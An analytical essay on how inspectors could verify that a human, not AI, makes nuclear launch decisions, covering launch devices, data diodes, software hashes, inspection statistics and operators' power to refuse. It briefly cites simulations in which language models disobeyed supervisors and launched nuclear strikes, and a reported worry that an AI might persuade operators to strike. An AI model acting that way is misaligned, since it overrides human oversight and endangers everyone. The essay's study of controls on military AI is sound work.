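The host country would first declare every place where people or machines compose, authenticate or send launch orders. For the United States, these would include at least the Pentagon and Strategic Command's headquarters, plus any reserve command posts that would take over if an attack destroyed them.

This list would be much shorter than a list of everything in NC3. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many more networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into them or could. The boundary is also moving. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services, with bringing nuclear command into that network as one of its five lines of effort. An inspector who had to find every system that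 might influence a launch decision would probably never finish. But a satellite that reports a missile plume can't send a launch order, so for this claim the host could leave it off the list.

Inspectors would see an inventory and then the buildings, vehicles or aircraft listed in it, so the host would reveal where its command posts are and show an enemy where to aim. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, has proposed a more limited exchange in an opinion piece for the *South China Morning Post*, which appeared in Russian as InoSMI's *Атака на одного — атака на всех* (2026). China, Russia and the United States would give each other lists of nuclear sites that they promise not to attack by non-nuclear means, as India and Pakistan do every January. Those lists protect the sites on them, but a list of command posts would do so only if the rival also promised to spare them, and few generals would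 rely on that promise in a nuclear war.

Researchers at Princeton University proposed a partial answer in 2019, for declarations of warheads. The host encrypts each entry separately, gives the inspectors the whole encrypted list, and decrypts only the entries they pick. The host can't alter the list afterwards without the inspectors noticing, and the inspectors learn only about the sites they visit. The method doesn't detect a site that the host left off the list before encrypting it.

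### Hiding secrets from an inspector

The host has to show inspectors enough to judge the claim of human control without revealing codes, routes or war plans. Earlier agreements offer two methods for doing this.

Managed access lets the host decide how inspectors see a place. The best-known rules for it cover challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member state can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden doesn't break the treaty. States have practised such inspections, but none is known to have requested a real one.

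These rules would work poorly for command systems. Covering a computer does little to hinder a search for nerve agent, but in a command system the computer may be what inspectors need to examine. The delay allowed is also too long. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival, and the host can then take up to 108 hours before letting them inside the site. Those five days are plenty of time to reinstall software, though not long to dismantle a chemical plant and clean up the traces.

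An information barrier is a device that takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed yes or no. Britain and Norway worked on one from 2007, as part of a project on how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. Their device measured gamma rays from a container and lit a green or red light, depending on whether it found plutonium of the kind used in weapons. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, with a harmless radioactive source in place of the plutonium, and British officials played the foreign inspectors. The inspectors could follow the object from room to room using seals, tags and cameras, but they had to take the host's word that it was a real weapon to begin with.

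The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attempted a larger effort, the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002. The agency wanted to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, without learning the shape or exact mass of the parts. Engineers designed equipment that would give yes-or-no results on whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The three parties judged the method workable and drafted most of a model agreement. Neither government ever placed its material under that agreement, so a workable method was not enough to bring about inspections.

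All these methods depend on something physical that the host can't easily fake. Plutonium emits gamma rays whether or not the host wants it to. Fujimoto and Benz make the same point about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has nothing comparable that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. This is the main reason to look for the human step in hardware and inspect the AI model as little as possible.

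### The device that needs a person

The hardware would be whatever a person uses to act, such as a pair of keys, a reader for a code card, or a keypad on its own circuit. The inspector would ask the host's operators to send a practice order with dummy codes. The order should come out when all of them take part, but not when one holds back. The inspector would then look inside the device to see whether the order passes through it and whether any wire bypasses it.

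The host would reveal the design of the device, but could cover the codes, the message format, the destinations and nearly everything else in the room. It couldn't cover the cables, since a cover might hide a second connection. A reasonable compromise would let the inspector see every cable that enters or leaves the device without learning where each one goes. The host could still cheat by building a bypass outside the room, which would make the device irrelevant even if it worked perfectly in the demonstration.

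The *South China Morning Post* reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent weeks discussing AI in nuclear command before the Shenzhen summit, and a source told the newspaper that the subject was easy to agree on, according to InoSMI's Russian translation, *Исторический договор* (2026). Pravda.Ru, a less reliable Russian site that cites the newspaper for the talks, describes specific designs for similar hardware in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. Launch systems would have no physical connection to networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence data would reach command centres only through one-way links called data diodes, with a human operator at the link. The designs also include analog fuses and mechanical authentication with two keys. Pravda.Ru names nobody behind these ideas and gives no sign that the three governments discussed them, so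 they are best read as an outline of what engineers might offer.

The two-key lock is the easiest of these to inspect, because a visitor can watch its metal parts move. The analog fuses are the least clear, since Pravda.Ru doesn't explain what would trip them.

A data diode is also simple. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can travel only one way. An inspector could confirm this by looking at both ends. A diode that lets intelligence flow into a command centre stops the centre's secrets from leaking out, but it would still let in an AI's mistaken warning, which the human operator would have to catch. To keep AI away from the launch equipment, the diode should point outwards, so that the equipment can report its status but accept no data from the analytical network.

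### Whether software could take the person's place

Even a device with no bypass is little proof of human control if software can do what the person does, either by using a copy of the person's code or by sending the electrical signal that the key produces.

A computer that tried a trillion values every second for a year would have roughly one chance in ten billion billion of guessing a code of 128 binary digits, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The greater risk is that somebody has stored a copy where a machine can read it. An inspector can watch an officer take a code card from a safe, but can't show that no other copy exists in the country.

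Engineers can make the code harder to copy. A sealed device could generate the code internally, never release it, and respond only when a person presses a button on its case. The inspector would then need to know that the device was sealed, that it had no other output, and that nothing else, such as a motor behind a panel, could press the button. The last condition is one of the few here that an inspector could check just by looking.

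An instruction to the AI is weak evidence of human control. Someone could tell a planning system never to send an order without approval and show inspectors the text, but the system might not obey it. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes. These were role-playing exercises, and there are no reports of a military connecting such a model to real weapons. Still, they give inspectors good reason to examine what a model's computer can physically reach rather than what the model has been told.

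### Matching the inspected device to the one in service

An inspector's approval of one device applies to other command posts only if their devices are the same, and it remains valid only as long as nobody changes anything.

Inspectors could check the hardware with ordinary arms control methods. Under New START, every long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number, which inspectors could read and compare with a database. The host could number its launch devices in the same way and close each with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. In doing so, it would reveal how many devices it has and roughly where they are.

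Inspectors also need to know that the units in service lack a hidden feature, but they can't take those units apart. Specialists in information barriers have a solution in which the host delivers more devices than it needs, and the inspectors choose at random which to dismantle in their own laboratory and which to put into service. If the host delivers ten and has rigged one, dismantling five gives the inspectors a 50% chance of finding it. The dismantled units never go back, because the host would worry that the inspectors had added something.

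The usual tool for checking software is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a program. Changing even one character of the program gives a different string. The inspector could record the hash at one site and compare it with the hashes at other sites without seeing the program. An information barrier could show the inspector only a green or red light to indicate whether the hashes match.

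Inspectors would face a different form of the gap that Britain and Norway found. Matching hashes show that every site runs the same program, but not that the program waits for a person to act. To check that, someone the inspectors trust would have to read the original, which the host would be reluctant to allow. The host could avoid this difficulty by putting the human step into a separate program of a few hundred lines that does nothing else and contains no secrets. Both sides could read that program, while the large planning software, which contains the sensitive material, would stay closed.

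Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres, where inspectors might count chips, measure electricity use or have the chips sign a report of what they are running. Signed reports could help here, because a launch device could also sign the hash of its software. Counting chips and measuring electricity would not help, because although training a leading model takes a building full of chips, a classifier that recognises missile launches might run on one ordinary server. A state that was cheating could hide that server, or run the classifier in a data centre that also does routine administrative work.

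### Updates

Armed forces have to repair their software, and each repair changes the hash. The host could report each change. If a government updated 250 systems four times a year, its rival would receive 1,000 notices, or almost three a day, and would have to decide which ones to ask about. Each notice would also give the rival a clue about what had gone wrong and when. If the agreement covered only the small program that waits for a person, there might be one notice every few years.

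Fujimoto and Benz observe that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. An agreement that named particular models would soon be out of date, which is another reason to limit it to the launch device.

The host could hide an update's content and show only the new hash and a fresh demonstration that the device still waits. A cheat would prepare the dangerous version in advance and install it in a crisis as an urgent repair. No government would agree to wait for a foreign inspector before fixing its command system in a crisis, so any realistic agreement would let governments make repairs first and explain them later. The inspectors' evidence would then be good only until the first emergency, when people would most want to rely on it.

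### Routes nobody declared

Inspectors can't visit every site every week, so they would choose some at random. Suppose the host has declared 50 sites and secretly altered two of them so that an order can go out without a person. If the inspectors visit *n* sites, the chance that they miss both altered sites is (50 − *n*)(49 − *n*) / (50 × 49). With ten visits, this is (40 × 39) / (50 × 49), or about 64%, so they have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one altered site.

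| Sites visited | Chance of finding at least one altered site | The same, if inspectors recognise an altered site only half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 19% |
| 18 | 60% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 34 | 90% | 57% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% |

Eighteen visits would match New START's yearly quota. A 90% chance of finding an altered site takes 34 visits, or about two-thirds of the sites. The right-hand column is probably closer to reality, because an altered command post may look and behave just like an unaltered one during a visit. Inspectors could instead make fewer visits a year over a longer period, choosing ten sites afresh each year. Their chance of finding an altered site would reach about 90% after five years, assuming they always recognise one and the host leaves the two altered sites as they are.

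These figures apply only to routes through the 50 declared sites. If the host has built a 51st site, or a radio link that bypasses all the declared ones, inspectors would not find it even by visiting all 50. A planner who wanted to cheat would know this and would rather build something new than tamper with a site that foreigners might visit.

How much inspections should reassure an analyst depends heavily on where a cheat would hide an automatic launcher. Suppose the analyst from the earlier example, who is 95% sure that the other side has no such launcher, learns that inspectors visited 34 sites and found nothing. If every cheat would alter declared sites, the analyst's confidence should rise to 99.5%. If four cheats out of five would build an undeclared route instead, it should rise only to just under 96%, which is less than the almost 97% that the Lima affirmation itself produced in the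 earlier example. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they suggest that a big inspection effort at declared sites might provide little reassurance.

Inspectors could look for an undeclared route by asking to visit undeclared places, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. To know which places to ask for, they would in practice need a defector, an intercepted message or a satellite photograph of unexplained antennas. A satellite photograph cannot show whether an antenna is connected to a computer that can compose launch orders.

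Inspectors could instead start from the weapons. If every launcher needs a crew to turn keys, an undeclared transmitter can't fire anything by itself, and inspectors don't have to find it. Silos would be the easiest to inspect. For submarines and mobile launchers, the host could offer vessels in port or vehicles in their garages, since their positions on patrol are among its most important secrets. But these inspections would show only that people carry out a launch. A machine might still have decided on it and sent the crew a valid order, which they are trained to obey. Evidence about the crews would therefore bear on the longer 2022 wording but hardly at all on the Lima sentence.

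### Whether the person can refuse

An operator who must press a button and may not decline has no control over the decision, so inspectors would want to know what happens after a refusal. They could read the regulations and training manuals, and watch an exercise in which an operator refuses without warning the others beforehand.

If an officer refuses, the system might stop and wait. It might carry on regardless, in which case the person was only on the loop and the claim of human control is false. Or it might pass the request to somebody else. This meets the claim as worded, but it can make a refusal ineffective. If the system asks ten officers in turn, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, there is still a 65% chance that at least one says yes. An inspector would therefore learn more by asking how many refusals it takes to stop an order than by asking only whether an officer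 may refuse.

Governments might not want to disclose how many officers would have to refuse before a launch failed, because an enemy could use the number to work out how many to bribe or threaten. Part of this information is public for the United States, where two missile crews out of five are enough to carry out a launch. That rule keeps a few reluctant officers from weakening deterrence, but a foreign inspector could reasonably count it as a limit on officers' freedom to refuse.

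The host could hide names, thresholds and code words and still let inspectors see that a refusal stops a practice order. Inspectors would find it harder to see what happens afterwards to an officer who refuses. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. A rule that permits refusal does little if officers believe that using it, or even asking about it, will end their careers. An inspector could interview some officers, but a superior would probably be in the room, and the host could cheat simply by choosing which officers the inspector met.

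### What no inspection of the hardware can reach

An inspector doesn't need to understand the AI to make progress on determining whether a launch physically requires a human step. But inspecting the launch device can't show how much AI influenced the human's choice.

According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. The claim covers only the last of these. Two countries could have identical two-key devices but warn their leaders of an attack in different ways. In one, officers might compare two kinds of sensor and telephone the radar station before warning the leader, while in the other the leader might read one sentence from an AI system saying that an attack is under way. An inspector who examined only the devices would not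 find this difference.

An inspector could find some evidence about the earlier functions, such as whether raw sensor readings reach a person as well as the AI, whether reports are labeled when a language model helped write them, or whether a record exists of what appeared on the leader's screen. These facts about equipment and paperwork wouldn't show whether the person read the raw data or had time to doubt the summary. The problem is worse if, as Shanahan worries, decision-makers don't know that AI is shaping their picture of events, because then they couldn't tell an inspector even if they wanted to.

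A government could measure automation bias among its own staff by giving two groups of officers the same simulated warning, showing the AI's assessment to only one group, and comparing how many in each recommend a launch. The result would apply to the officers and system tested. It would be weaker evidence about a president, who is one person and takes part in few exercises, and no evidence about a different system used the next year. A rival would also have no way of knowing whether the government had withheld an experiment that went badly.

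Examining the AI model instead wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained model do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods can't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Even a perfect reading of the model would describe only its advice, and the dispute is over what the person did with that advice. Pravda.Ru reports that researchers also worry that a very capable AI with a vague goal, such as protecting the country, might try to persuade its operators to strike, which could happen with every key, card and seal working as designed.

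### Demonstrations, exercises and briefings

Inspecting fielded systems would reveal a lot while proving little, so less demanding measures look better by comparison than they would for missiles. Starting with a demonstration has a useful precedent. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site to compare ways of estimating its yield. Neither side inspected anything secret. Two years later, the two governments signed detailed verification rules for a treaty on test yields that had been pending since 1974.

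A demonstration of a launch device could work in a similar way. Each side would build a model of a two-key device that no one uses, show that it produces no order without two people, and let the other side take it apart. The demonstration would prove nothing about the real command posts, but both sides would learn whether they mean the same thing by "a human step", which they need to know before any inspection.

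| Measure | What the other side learns | What the host gives away | How a cheat escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal briefing | The official procedure, and which questions the host won't answer | Very little | Describes a different system |
| Demonstration of a model device | That the host knows how to require a person, and what it means by this | The design of the model | Uses something else in service |
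| Observed exercise | That people take part in a practice launch, and what a refusal does | Some staffing and timing | Keeps an automatic mode for crises |
| Random visits to declared sites | That the visited sites matched the claim on the day | Locations, number and layout of sites | Builds an undeclared route |

Observed exercises probably reveal the most for the effort involved. They show people doing the job under some time pressure, and if the two sides held them every year, observers might notice a change in procedure. But Shanahan considers exercises insufficient even for a government studying its own command system, because no simulation fully captures how the system would work in a real crisis. A foreign observer would see much less than the host does.

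A government could also start alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. In such a review, a government searches its own systems for ways a weapon could be used by mistake or without authorization. A rival would learn nothing directly from the review, but the government would then know enough about its own command system to brief the rival honestly.
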